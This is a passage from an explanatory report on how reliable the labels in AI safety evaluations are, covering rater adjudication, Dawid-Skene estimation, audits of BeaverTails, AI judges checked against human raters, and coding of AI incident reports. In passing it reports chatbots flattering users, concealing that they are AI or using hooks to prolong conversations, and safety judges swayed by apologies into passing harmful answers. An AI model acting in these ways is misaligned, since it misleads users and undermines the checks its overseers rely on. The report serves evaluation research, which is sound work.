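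Adjudication is a less laborious way to get reference labels. Two people label every item independently, and a third decides the items they disagree on. Suppose each person mislabels a random 10% of items. The first two will disagree on 18% of the items and will both be wrong on 1%. The third person mislabels a tenth of that 18%, so the final error rate is 1% + 1.8%, or 2.8%. A majority vote of three has the same error rate but needs a third label for every item.

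This works much less well if the errors are not independent. If 5% of the items contain a coded threat that none of the three people recognizes, all three will call those items safe. The adjudicator will never see them, so the error rate can't fall below 5%. Also sending the adjudicator some of the items they agreed on helps only if the adjudicator knows something the others don't.

### Estimating the truth and the raters' errors together

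A majority vote treats all raters as equally good. A method published by the statisticians Dawid and Skene in 1979 instead uses the labels alone to estimate each rater's sensitivity and specificity, along with the probability that each item is unsafe. It starts with a guess at the true labels, then alternates between estimating the raters' error rates from those labels and using the error rates to weight the raters' votes and update the labels.

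Suppose raters A, B and C label the same 1,000 responses.

| A | B | C | Responses | Majority vote | Probability of "unsafe" after one round | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flag | Flag | 74 | Unsafe | 99% | 97% |
| Flag | Flag | Pass | 78 | Unsafe | 93% | 92% |
| Flag | Pass | Flag | 36 | Unsafe | 59% | 50% |
| Pass | Flag | Flag | 26 | Unsafe | 54% | 31% |
| Flag | Pass | Pass | 72 | Safe | 18% | 25% |
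| Pass | Flag | Pass | 62 | Safe | 15% | 13% |
| Pass | Pass | Flag | 164 | Safe | 2% | 1% |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | 488 | Safe | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The starting guess is the majority vote, which labels 214 responses unsafe. By that standard, A correctly flags 188 of the 214 (88%) and wrongly flags 72 of the other 786 (9%). The corresponding rates are 83% and 8% for B, and 64% and 21% for C.

The next step uses these rates to calculate how likely each response is to be unsafe:

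$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{\pi \prod_j u_j}{\pi \prod_j u_j + (1-\pi)\prod_j v_j}$$

Here $\pi$ is the prevalence, $u_j$ is the probability that rater $j$ would give this label to an unsafe response, and $v_j$ is the probability that they would give it to a safe one. The resulting probabilities replace the majority vote, so a response with a 54% probability of being unsafe counts as 0.54 of an unsafe response in the next estimate of the raters' error rates.

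After many rounds the numbers stop changing, here at a prevalence of 20%. A catches 90% of unsafe responses and B catches 80%, and each wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. C catches 50% and wrongly flags 25%. For the 26 responses that B and C flagged and A passed, the product for "unsafe" is 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.008, and the product for "safe" is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.018. The probability of "unsafe" is therefore 0.008 / 0.026, or 31%, even though two of the three raters flagged them.

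Choosing the more likely label each time would leave about 64 wrong labels, a small improvement on the majority vote's 74. Learning that C misses half of the harm is more useful, since the team can then retrain C or check C's other work.

The method assumes that a rater's error rates are the same for every item. GLAD, a later method, relaxes this assumption by estimating the items' difficulty along with the raters' ability. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses GLAD for comparison.

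Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that raters make their errors independently. If B and C had both learned the same mistaken rule, the method would overestimate their accuracy and underestimate A's. Three raters can't expose this problem, because the frequencies of their eight possible label patterns supply only seven independent numbers and the model has seven quantities to estimate, so it can usually fit the data perfectly. With a fourth rater, there are fifteen numbers for nine quantities, and a poor fit is a warning that the errors may not be independent. But if every rater mistakes polite wording for safety, the model may still fit very well, and its estimates of the true labels will contain the same mistake.

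### What the agreement in BeaverTails implies

Readers can roughly estimate how many labels are wrong even when a dataset's creators publish only an agreement rate. For *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), more than 70 crowdworkers labeled question-answer pairs as safe or unsafe. They also ranked several answers to the same question by harmlessness and, separately, by helpfulness. They agreed on 81.68% of the safe/unsafe labels but on only 60.91% of the harmlessness comparisons, where random choices would agree about 50% of the time.

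If each item has one right answer and every rater errs at random at rate $e$, two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

Solving for $e$ gives an error rate of about 10% for the safe/unsafe labels and 27% for the comparisons. Sincere differences of judgment make these estimates too high, and shared mistakes make them too low. A majority vote of three labels would reduce the 10% error rate to about 3% if the errors were independent. The larger release of BeaverTails averages 3.34 labels per pair, but the smaller one, with 30,207 pairs, has only one label per pair.

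Comparisons are harder because both answers may be about equally harmful. Ji and colleagues also required raters to rank safe answers above unsafe ones. Raters could therefore choose freely only when both answers were safe or both were unsafe, and their agreement on those pairs was probably lower than 60.91%.

A quality control team re-evaluated the labels and kept in regular contact with the researchers. This check can catch careless work and labels that don't follow the researchers' interpretation of the rules, but not errors in that interpretation.

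### Checking labels against similar texts

Checking hundreds of thousands of labels by hand is expensive, so Zhu, Wang and colleagues built software that compares similar texts (*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, 2023). It turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the two most similar texts. The researchers assume that all three texts have the same true label, so the software treats their labels as three raters' labels for one text and estimates the error rates from how often they agree. It also flags the labels that agree least with the labels of similar texts.

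The software flagged an average of 6.16% of labels in 11 datasets, ranging from 2.22% to 15.11%. It flagged 6.96% in BeaverTails. One flagged pair had the label "unsafe" although the answer only told the user that nobody can legally hack Amazon to get free books.

People did not verify most of the 6.16% that Zhu and colleagues describe as errors they found and fixed. In a test on toxicity labels from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, reviewers checked 1,000 labels that the software had flagged and 1,000 that it had not. They found 415 errors among the flagged labels and 189 among the unflagged ones. The software had flagged 415 of the 604 errors, which the paper reports as a hit rate of 68.71%.

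That rate does not apply to the whole dataset, because flagged labels made up half of the test and only 4.82% of the dataset. Weighting each group by its real size gives

$$0.0482 \times 0.415 + 0.9518 \times 0.189 = 0.020 + 0.180 = 0.20$$

By the reviewers' standard, about 20% of the toxicity labels were wrong, and the software flagged only a tenth of those. It would also have changed 585 correct labels among the 1,000 it flagged. The reviewers may have been using a different standard from the original, which counted a comment as toxic if 30% of its raters thought so. Even so, a small language model trained on the changed labels scored better on the rechecked comments, with F1 rising from 47.3 to 53.9. Label changes can help training even when many of them are wrong, perhaps because most of these added examples of the rarer, toxic class.

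The software can't find an error that similar texts share. If raters regularly mistake a slang insult for a friendly remark, the comments that contain it will have the same wrong label, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

The highest figure, 15.11%, is for Anthropic's Harmless data and mostly reflects how comparisons were converted into labels. The original raters had chosen the less harmful of two conversations. Zhu and colleagues split each pair and labelled the chosen conversation harmless and the other harmful, even though both might be harmful. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read 4,200 of the chosen conversations for *Beyond the Safety Bundle* and judged 43.7% harmful. In another 44.5%, the model had failed to give a useful answer, and the remaining 11.8% were acceptable. Since chosen conversations make up half of the split data, at least a fifth of its labels are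 wrong by this count, even if every original comparison was right.

### An audit under a different policy

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two AI agents debate whether a response is safe, citing passages from written policies, and a third agent scores the result. The CourtGuard audit changed 22 of the 150 BeaverTails labels it examined (14.67%). This percentage is not an error rate, because the audit applied different rules to a different unit than the original labeling did.

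BeaverTails labels a question and answer as a pair, which counts as safe only if it is free of risk in all 14 categories, including controversial topics and non-violent unethical behaviour. CourtGuard judges the response, with the question as context, under policies from OpenAI and the industry group MLCommons. The MLCommons rules that CourtGuard reproduces permit general information that anyone can find with a search engine. If a user asks how burglars choose houses and the model gives a few commonplace facts, it would be reasonable for a BeaverTails rater to call the pair unsafe and for a CourtGuard reviewer to call the response safe.

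The 14.67% also cannot be applied to the rest of BeaverTails. The accuracy and F1 scores that Suleymanov and colleagues report imply that roughly 90% of the sampled pairs were labeled "unsafe", compared with 55% of the larger release. The audit therefore had little chance of finding harmful pairs labeled "safe".

Some of CourtGuard's corrections to other datasets are persuasive. For example, one dataset had labelled as safe a response that recommends cinnamon and raw eggs for regulating blood sugar in diabetes. But CourtGuard's most accurate version was itself wrong on about 8% of responses that three people had labelled under the MLCommons policy. Suleymanov and colleagues found the mislabelled examples by examining cases where CourtGuard and the dataset disagreed, so they would have missed any that both got wrong.

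### Few wrong verdicts, many wrong details

Software generated and filtered the 1,000 agent runs in ATBench, and then Li and colleagues audited the labels on every run. Two reviewers checked each run independently, and a third settled disagreements. The reviewers changed only 5 of the safe/unsafe verdicts but 165 detailed labels, spread over 129 of the 497 unsafe runs. Of these 165 changes, 67 were the failure-mode changes mentioned earlier, 64 concerned the source of the risk, and 34 concerned the resulting harm.

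Detailed labels are harder to get right because reviewers had to choose among 8 sources of risk, 14 kinds of failure and 10 kinds of harm. Reviewers changed few verdicts, but this is weak evidence that the rest are correct. The software had written each run to a plan that specified the intended verdict, and the reviewers saw the existing label. All five reviewers came from the author team, so they would probably share any misunderstanding in its guidelines.

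In the separate test, three people labelled 50 unsafe runs from scratch, but the test covered only the detailed labels. Their labels matched the corrected ones 84.7% of the time for both the source of the risk and the harm, so considerable disagreement remained even after the audit. Li and colleagues report no similar test of the verdicts, although a wrong verdict matters more to anyone using the benchmark to compare safety filters.

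### Suspicious patterns in models' answers

Land and Bikel look for wrong labels in the answers of 114 AI models to 20,986 benchmark questions, some of which ask which of several responses is better or safer. If a label is right, stronger models should match it more often than weaker ones. If stronger models match it less often, the label is suspect. To measure this, they use item response theory, a method from educational testing:

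$$P(\text{match}) = c + (d - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, so the chance of a match goes from $c$ for very weak models to $d$ for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fit the curve twice to each question, once with $d = 1$ and once with $d = 0$. They flag the question if the curve with $d = 0$ fits better, which means the strongest models' answers tend not to match the label.

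This method flagged 874 questions, of which 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. But there were about 18,000 unflagged questions, so it missed roughly 550 bad labels and caught only a little more than half of the total (about 710 of 1,260). In the five subsets on safety, it flagged between 4% and 7% of the questions it could test.

GPT-5.4 determined which labels were wrong, using the judgments of several strong models. It was also one of the 114 models, but leaving it out hardly changed the ranking of suspect labels. Land and Bikel acknowledge that the remaining models may share its biases, and that strong models sometimes give the same plausible wrong answer. They recommend using the flags to choose questions for review, not to change labels automatically.

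The method also cannot detect wrong labels on questions where all models agree. Before fitting the curves, Land and Bikel set aside 1,685 questions, many about safety, that every text-generating model had answered the same way. Most of these answers matched the label. If one of those labels was wrong, every model had made the same mistake, and the answers would not show it.

### Correcting a reported rate

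Suppose 2% of a model's responses are unsafe, and the raters have 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Of 1,000 responses, 20 are unsafe, and the raters flag 18 of them. They also flag 49 of the 980 safe ones. That makes 67 flagged responses, so the measured rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

In general, with prevalence $\pi$, sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$, the measured rate $q$ is

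$$q = \pi \, Se + (1 - \pi)(1 - Sp)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the correction, which epidemiologists call the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

$$\pi = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1} = \frac{0.067 + 0.95 - 1}{0.90 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.017}{0.85} = 0.02$$

For rare harms, the corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. Assuming a specificity of 94% gives a corrected rate of 0.8%, and assuming 96% gives 3.1%. An estimate of 95% based on 200 safe responses has a margin of about three points either way, which allows corrected rates from below zero to 5.3%. Reducing the margin to half a point takes about 7,300 safe responses.

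The error rates also have to come from the same kind of data as the measured rate. In Civil Comments, 14% of comments had the label "toxic", and Zhu and colleagues' software estimated a sensitivity of 77.3% and a specificity of 70.3%. The formula gives an impossible prevalence of −33%, so the estimated error rates can't be right for the dataset as a whole.

A team can avoid the formula by having experts check random samples of flagged and unflagged responses, then weighting the results by the size of each group. In the example, the experts would find that about 27% of the flagged responses and 0.2% of the unflagged ones are truly unsafe. The overall unsafe share is 0.067 × 0.27 + 0.933 × 0.002, which is again 2%. This method also needs a large sample, because 500 unflagged responses would contain only about one unsafe response.

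Both approaches rely on the experts' labels being correct. Suppose a quarter of the unsafe responses contain a danger that neither the raters nor the experts recognize. The raters treat these responses like safe ones, so the measured rate falls to about 6.3%. Judged against the experts' labels, the raters would still have 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the corrected rate would be 1.5% instead of 2%. Having the same experts check more responses would narrow the margin of error around 1.5% but would not bring the estimate closer to 2%.

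## When an AI model does the labelling

Judge models now produce most safety scores because they label thousands of responses faster and more cheaply than people can. A judge usually gets the same material as a human rater (the response, a definition and the answer options) and returns a label. A judge's systematic errors can affect the results of every study that uses it, whereas a careless human rater affects only the items they label. Teams therefore have to test a judge on their own task before relying on its labels.

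### Comparing a judge with people

To validate an AI judge, a team has several people label a sample of items independently, without seeing the judge's labels. The team then works out how often the judge agrees with a person and how often two people agree. Judge-human agreement of 80% is poor if people agree with each other on 95% of the items, and good if they agree on 78%.

*Eudaimonia* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI judge with human labellers on a benchmark of whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, decides whether a response breaks one of nine rules, for example by flattering the user or by hiding that it comes from an AI. Six people labelled 90 responses, two to each response. The judge agreed with a person 86.7% of the time (a kappa of 0.71), and two people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (a kappa of 0.76).

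By these figures, the judge is almost as good as a second person. But the sample is only 90 responses, and the 95% interval for the human figure alone runs from about 81% to 94%. The six people also belonged to the research group, which had reworded the rules until the judge's verdicts matched the group's own reading of them. People outside the group might therefore agree with the judge less often.

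A second study, with 20 new responses for each rule, gave results by category. The table shows four of the nine rules.

| Behaviour that the rule forbids | Two people | Claude Opus 4.6 and a person | GPT-5.4 and a person | Gemini 3.1 Pro and a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing personal details | 95% | 97.5% | 92.5% | 87.5% |
| Claiming to have emotions | 85% | 92.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Using hooks to prolong the conversation | 95% | 82.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
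| Flattering the user | 90% | 70% | 65% | 65% |
| All nine rules | 86.7% | 82.2% | 71.7% | 79.4% |

Each figure is rough because it is based on 20 responses per rule. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 matched people at least as well as people matched each other on the first two rules, but did far worse on flattery. A developer who wanted to know how often a chatbot flatters its users couldn't rely on the overall figure.

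The AI judge and the human raters also need the same instructions, but researchers often neglect this. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how several papers had used SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries with human ratings. The original raters scored five summaries side by side from 1 to 5. The later papers had judges score summaries one at a time or in pairs, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and one paper didn't define fluency. Poor agreement between the judges and the raters could then come from the changed task, and good agreement would be hard to interpret.

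A team can use the same human labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which it needs to correct a measured rate for the judge's errors.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

These comparisons don't settle how close to human agreement a judge must come. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer. At least three people and the judge label the same sample of 50 to 100 items. Suppose three experts, A, B and C, have marked 100 responses as safe or unsafe.

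1. **Leave one person out.** Set A aside. For each response, count how many of the other two gave the same label as the judge, and how many gave the same label as A.
2. **Compare.** The judge scores a point if it matches at least as many of the others as A does. A scores a point if A matches at least as many as the judge does, so both score on a tie. Say that they tie on 84 responses, that B and C side with the judge on 7, and that they side with A on 9. The judge then has 91 points and A has 93.
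3. **Allow for cost.** A judge is much cheaper than a person, so the test subtracts an allowance from A's score. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
4. **Count wins.** Repeat the comparison with B left out and then with C left out, and count how many of the three the judge beats.
5. **Apply the 0.5 rule.** The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

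In symbols, the judge beats person $j$ if the data show convincingly that

$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

where $\rho_j^f$ is the judge's share of points, $\rho_j^h$ is the person's share and $\varepsilon$ is the allowance. For A this is 0.91 > 0.93 − 0.2. A paired t-test checks that the result isn't an accident of which responses were in the sample:

$$t = \frac{(0.93 - 0.91) - 0.2}{0.040} = -4.5$$

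Here 0.040 is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. A value this far below zero is very unlikely to arise by chance, so the judge beats A. Because the test runs once per person, Calderon and colleagues also apply a correction that limits false wins. If the judge also beats B but not C, its winning rate is 2/3 and it passes.

A "win" means only that the judge isn't worse than the expert by more than the allowance, so the judge beat A in this example even though A matched the other experts slightly more often. The allowance is largest for experts because their time costs the most. For high-stakes work, Calderon and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold than 0.5.

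The researchers tested six models from 2024 and earlier on ten datasets. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with at least one type of prompt, but results varied within datasets. For example, one dataset contains experts' ratings of ten aspects of AI replies to queer teenagers who had asked for emotional support. All six models did well at judging whether a reply was sensitive but failed on four of the ten aspects, including some that called for more emotional understanding.

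### What a pass shows

A pass supports only the claim that, for this task and prompt, using the judge is about as good as recruiting one more person from the same pool, once the saving is taken into account.

Measuring an AI judge's agreement with human annotators doesn't show that its labels are right, because the annotators' answers are the only standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge gets a perfect score by always giving the annotators' majority label. If most annotators overlook a coded threat, a judge that follows the majority overlooks it too and still gets a perfect score.

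For rare harms, the basic test can pass a judge that detects nothing. Suppose that three people all flag the same 5 responses out of 100, and the judge calls every response safe. The judge ties with each person on 95 responses and loses on 5, so it scores 0.95 and each person scores 1.00. That gap is within even the smallest allowance, and with 100 responses it also satisfies the t-test after the correction. The judge therefore counts as beating all three people and passes. Calderon and colleagues describe a modified version for unbalanced labels, and a team that studies rare harms needs either that version or a sample with many more harmful items.

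*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers and three others, proposes a test that doesn't have this problem. The test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. It repeats this on many resampled versions of the data. With three labels per item, the judge passes if the fall in alpha is reliably less than a tenth of the people's own disagreement, which is 1 minus their alpha. In the example above, the people's alpha is 1, so no fall is allowed. The judge would lower it to about 0.48 and fail. The newer test also works when different people label different items, as crowdworkers usually do.

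In simulations with known correct labels and 200 items, the newer test accepted 98% of the judges that were more accurate than the people, and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. Omar and colleagues then ran it on 18 models and 20 real datasets. Judges passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings (35%), or in 95 (47%) if each judge could use its best prompt. The second figure is somewhat inflated, since a judge with several prompts has several chances to pass by luck.

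The allowance in this test grows as people disagree more, and a judge that answers at random can pass when human alpha is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only if alpha is at least 0.2. In the older test, by contrast, heavy disagreement makes a pass less likely.

A judge can also pass the test while ignoring a minority of raters. When Omar and colleagues simulated a larger and a smaller group of raters with different views, a judge that followed the larger group usually passed. They suggest running the test separately within each group, which requires at least three labels per item from every group.

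### One judge, two groups of people

An AI judge's agreement with humans depends on which humans a team asks. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used the 1,600 summaries in SummEval because three experts and five crowdworkers had each rated all of them for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. A judge from the Qwen2.5 model family also rated them.

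| Comparison | Correlation, lowest to highest of the four qualities |
|---|---|
| Judge and the experts' average | 0.43 to 0.61 |
| Judge and the crowdworkers' average | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Experts' average and the crowdworkers' average | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| One crowdworker and the average of the other four | 0.61 to 0.63 |

Each crowdworker's ratings predicted the others' well, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. For coherence, their average rating had a reliability of 0.83, slightly higher than the experts' 0.79. A team that checked only reliability would have accepted both sets of ratings.

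The experts and the crowdworkers seem to have measured different things. Differences between the 16 programs that wrote the summaries explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, but only about 1% in the crowdworkers' scores, no more than chance would produce. The crowdworkers' scores varied with the news article instead, so they can't show which program writes better summaries, however consistent they are. As the AI judge grew to 64 times its original size, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06.

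Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right, and the data can't show why the groups disagreed. The experts saw one another's first scores before giving their final ones, so the groups differed in procedure as well as skill.

The same problem arises with safety data. Omar and colleagues included 300 DICES conversations in their experiments, and the crowd's alpha on these was 0.20. Replacing one of three human labels with a judge's lowered alpha for ten of the eleven judges, to between 0.06 and 0.16. Only Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model, raised it, to 0.22. This doesn't prove that Gemma is the best judge of safety, because the trust-and-safety expert for DICES was much stricter than the crowd, and a judge that applied the expert's standard would also have lowered alpha. Researchers who report a judge's agreement with people therefore need to specify who those people were.

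### When judges share a mistake

Many teams take a majority vote among several judges. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, tested how well this works for labelling the actions of AI agents. They stopped an agent at a risky point in a task, let it choose its next action, and had judges label the action safe or unsafe. For 84 actions, they compared the majority label from five judges with a human reference label.

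| Judges' vote | Actions | Majority matched the human label |
|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | 38 | 37 (97.4%) |
| Three or four agreed | 46 | 29 (63.0%) |
| All actions | 84 | 66 (78.6%) |

A split vote is a useful warning, because the 63% match on split votes (95% interval about 49% to 75%) is not far above the 50% expected from a coin toss between two labels. A team could accept the unanimous verdicts and have people review the rest. The 78.6% match in the sample doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because Shang and colleagues deliberately included many difficult cases. If all five judges agreed on 80% of the benchmark's actions, the overall match would be 0.8 × 97.4% + 0.2 × 63.0%, or about 91%.

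The vote improved accuracy surprisingly little. Individually, the judges matched the human label on 71% to 77% of the actions, so the majority of five was barely better than the best single judge. If judges of this quality made independent errors, a majority of five would be right about 89% of the time in a random sample. The sample wasn't random, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the judges often go wrong on the same actions. (The human label may be the wrong one in some of these cases.)

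Judge models learn from similar text and can pick up the same shortcuts. Chatbots commonly apologize when they refuse a dangerous request, so apologies tend to occur in safe responses. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested whether safety judges rely on this association. They added the same apology to different responses and checked whether the judges' verdicts changed. They did the same with citations and with offers to help with something else, and also varied the length and order of the responses. They concluded that AI safety judges are not robust to such features. If all five judges on a panel have learned to treat apologies as a sign of safety, they may unanimously label a response safe even if it apologizes and then explains how to make a weapon.

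The AI judges in *Eudaimonia* may also share an error in labelling flattery. On the flattery rule, pairs of judges agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.68 to 0.82, among the highest values for any rule. They agreed with people at only 0.33 to 0.44, although two people agreed with each other at 0.76. The judges probably have a similar idea of how much praise is too much, which differs from people's. This explanation is tentative because people labelled only 20 of the responses, while the judges' agreement with each other was measured on the full benchmark.

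Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in law. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, three models and three senior law students graded an AI's analyses of human rights cases. The models were consistent but agreed only weakly with the students, and Raina and colleagues call them reliable but not a valid substitute for people. Yet the models' average grades ranked the three prompts being tested in the same order as the students' averages did, so comparing only averages would have hidden the disagreement over individual analyses.

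Using judges from different developers gives some protection, mainly against a judge that favours its own developer's models. When Shang and colleagues replaced any judge that shared a developer with the model under test, the share of safe actions changed by at most 2 points. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 was more lenient than GPT-5.4 towards every model, and that the difference was 5.6 points larger for Anthropic's models. They attribute part of those 5.6 points to a general difference in how the two judges treat well-behaved models, and about 4 points remain for the Claude Opus models. Neither check can reveal an error that all the judges make.

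To look for errors that the AI judges share, a team needs human labels on items where the judges all agree. These items need to include some that could trigger a known shortcut, such as harmful responses with an apology added.

### When more than one label is defensible

Methods for validating an AI judge usually assume that each item has one right label. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) find that these methods can select the wrong judge when several labels are defensible.

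Suppose 100 people must call a response either safe or unsafe, and 70 choose "safe". An AI judge that answers "unsafe" counts as wrong. But the 70 may include 60 people who found both labels reasonable and picked one because they had to. In that case, 90 of the 100 would accept the judge's answer. If the 70 were all sure the response was safe, only 30 would accept it. The forced choice produces the same 70–30 split in both cases, so the labels can't show whether the judge made a mistake.

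According to Guerdan and colleagues, the result of validating an AI judge depends on how people give their ratings, how researchers combine those ratings, and which measure of agreement they use. Different choices can favour different judges, and so change the conclusions about the models those judges score. In their experiments, the judge selected by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one Guerdan and colleagues selected by allowing for more than one defensible label per item.

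A team can get the missing information by letting human raters mark every label they consider reasonable, at least for the validation sample. This is more useful for a borderline joke than for a working recipe for explosives, where a rater who accepts both labels has probably misread the response. If the developer's written policy settles the case, a label that contradicts it is wrong, even if many raters find it reasonable.

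### When the judge or the models change

A validation result applies to one judge with one prompt, and to the kinds of responses in the sample. Huang and colleagues had three judges score the same responses with the same rules.

| Model under test | Violations according to Claude Opus 4.6 | According to GPT-5.4 | According to Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 67.9% | 70.6% | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.5% | 41.2% | 29.3% |
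| GPT-5.5 | 27.6% | 34.7% | 25.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 13.6% | 18.9% | 16.2% |

All three judges ranked the models in almost the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.96, but they agreed much less on the rates. If a developer switched from the first judge to the second, Claude Opus 5.5's rate would worsen by nearly 13 points without any change in the model's behaviour. Comparisons between models with similar rates are also unreliable, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 are 0.9 points apart according to one judge and 6.5 according to another. Huang and colleagues had tuned the wording of their rules to Claude Opus 4.6, and they note that other judges may interpret the same wording differently.

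A newer model isn't always a better judge. In *TASTE*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models can judge AI safety research by having them choose between two research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so even the best result was at the edge of what luck could produce. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two scored near chance and one below it. A laboratory that had replaced its judge with the latest model would probably have gained nothing on this task.

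The models under test change as well. All 84 actions that people checked for *AURA-Eval* came from four leading models, but the benchmark covers 20, including open models that act unsafely much more often. The judges' accuracy on those models is unknown. New models may also phrase things differently. If a developer trains its chatbot to refuse without apologising, a judge that relies on apologies to recognise refusals may start to mark good refusals as unsafe.

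Retesting takes less work if the team has kept its human-labelled sample, because a new judge can label the same items in minutes. Developers also withdraw old models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the chatbots Huang and colleagues studied, became unavailable before a follow-up experiment. The team should keep the labels private, since Calderon and colleagues warn that models may have seen public datasets in training. When the models under test change, people also have to label some of the new responses.

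## Coding AI incidents and rating their severity

Researchers usually call the people who label incidents coders. A person rating a chatbot's response can read the whole response, but a coder usually has only a few news articles about the incident. The articles may leave out who built the system, what went wrong inside it or how many people it hurt. Coders can therefore disagree because they judge the same facts differently or because they make different assumptions about missing facts.

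### From news report to coded record

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have. In one, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. A coder has to answer several questions to turn such a report into a record.

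| Question | Baltimore case | Common difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Did an incident occur? | Yes, police detained a student | Some definitions include near misses |
| Was AI involved? | Yes, the detector raised the alarm | The harm might have happened without the AI |
| What was the harm? | Loss of rights and freedoms | One event can cause several harms |
| What was the cause? | An unreliable system | Several failures may have contributed |
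| How severe was it? | Not rated | Reports often omit the full extent of harm |
| How certain is the harm? | It had already happened | Reports may describe only an allegation or a fear |

Coding even this well-documented case required judgment. Jiao and colleagues coded the harm as a loss of autonomy because the student was not physically injured. They allowed only one main cause per incident and chose the detector's error, though they noted that nobody had checked the alarm before police responded. Another coder could reasonably choose the missing check instead, which would move the case from technical failures to deployment failures.

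Databases also differ on what counts as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) contrasts definitions that require actual harm, such as that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), with broader ones that include near misses. The AI Incident Database uses a broader one, so it lists Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as an incident. The OECD would probably call that a hazard, its term for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

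Coders then have to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. The database's editors describe this problem in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). For example, Dutch authorities wrongly accused many families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. A database could count this as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. Nobody knows exactly when the algorithm began to cause harm, either.

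### The main coding schemes

The AI Incident Database hosts several coding schemes, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

| Scheme | What it records | Use |
|---|---|---|
| CSET AI Harm Taxonomy, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Whether harm is tangible (observable injury, loss or damage) or intangible, and whether it has occurred or might occur | 214 incidents by 2024 |
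| Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) | The system's purpose, its technology and the technical cause of the failure | 188 incidents by 2024 |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Who or what caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and when it arose | Made for risks, now also used for incidents |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Seven domains of risk with 24 subdomains, such as discrimination and security vulnerabilities | Made for risks, now also used for incidents |
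| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Whether a group of news reports describes an incident, a hazard or neither | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards by mid-2026 |

The CSET team repeatedly revised its definitions, examples and procedures to make coders more consistent. Paeth and colleagues, who include one of the taxonomy's creators, say this reduced the variation but did not remove it, partly because coders have different cultural and personal experiences. They give no agreement coefficient for either CSET or GMF, so readers can't tell how much variation remains. They also say intangible harm is difficult to code because a coder often can't know whether it occurred or only could have.

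Coders using GMF record doubt more openly. They mark each label "known" or "potential", save the passage that supports it and explain their reasoning. A second coder can then see whether a disagreement comes from the evidence or from its interpretation. The scheme fits badly when someone deliberately misuses a system that works as designed, as with many deepfakes, because there is no technical failure to record.

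Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, had two AI models sort incidents into the 24 subdomains of the MIT domain taxonomy. Over three runs, the models agreed at a kappa of 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk, but only 0.66 to 0.84 on which organization had deployed the system. Both models come from Anthropic, so they may make the same mistakes. A person who coded 100 incidents agreed with the main model at 0.92, but that figure combines all the labels, so it doesn't show agreement on each one.

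### How much coders agree

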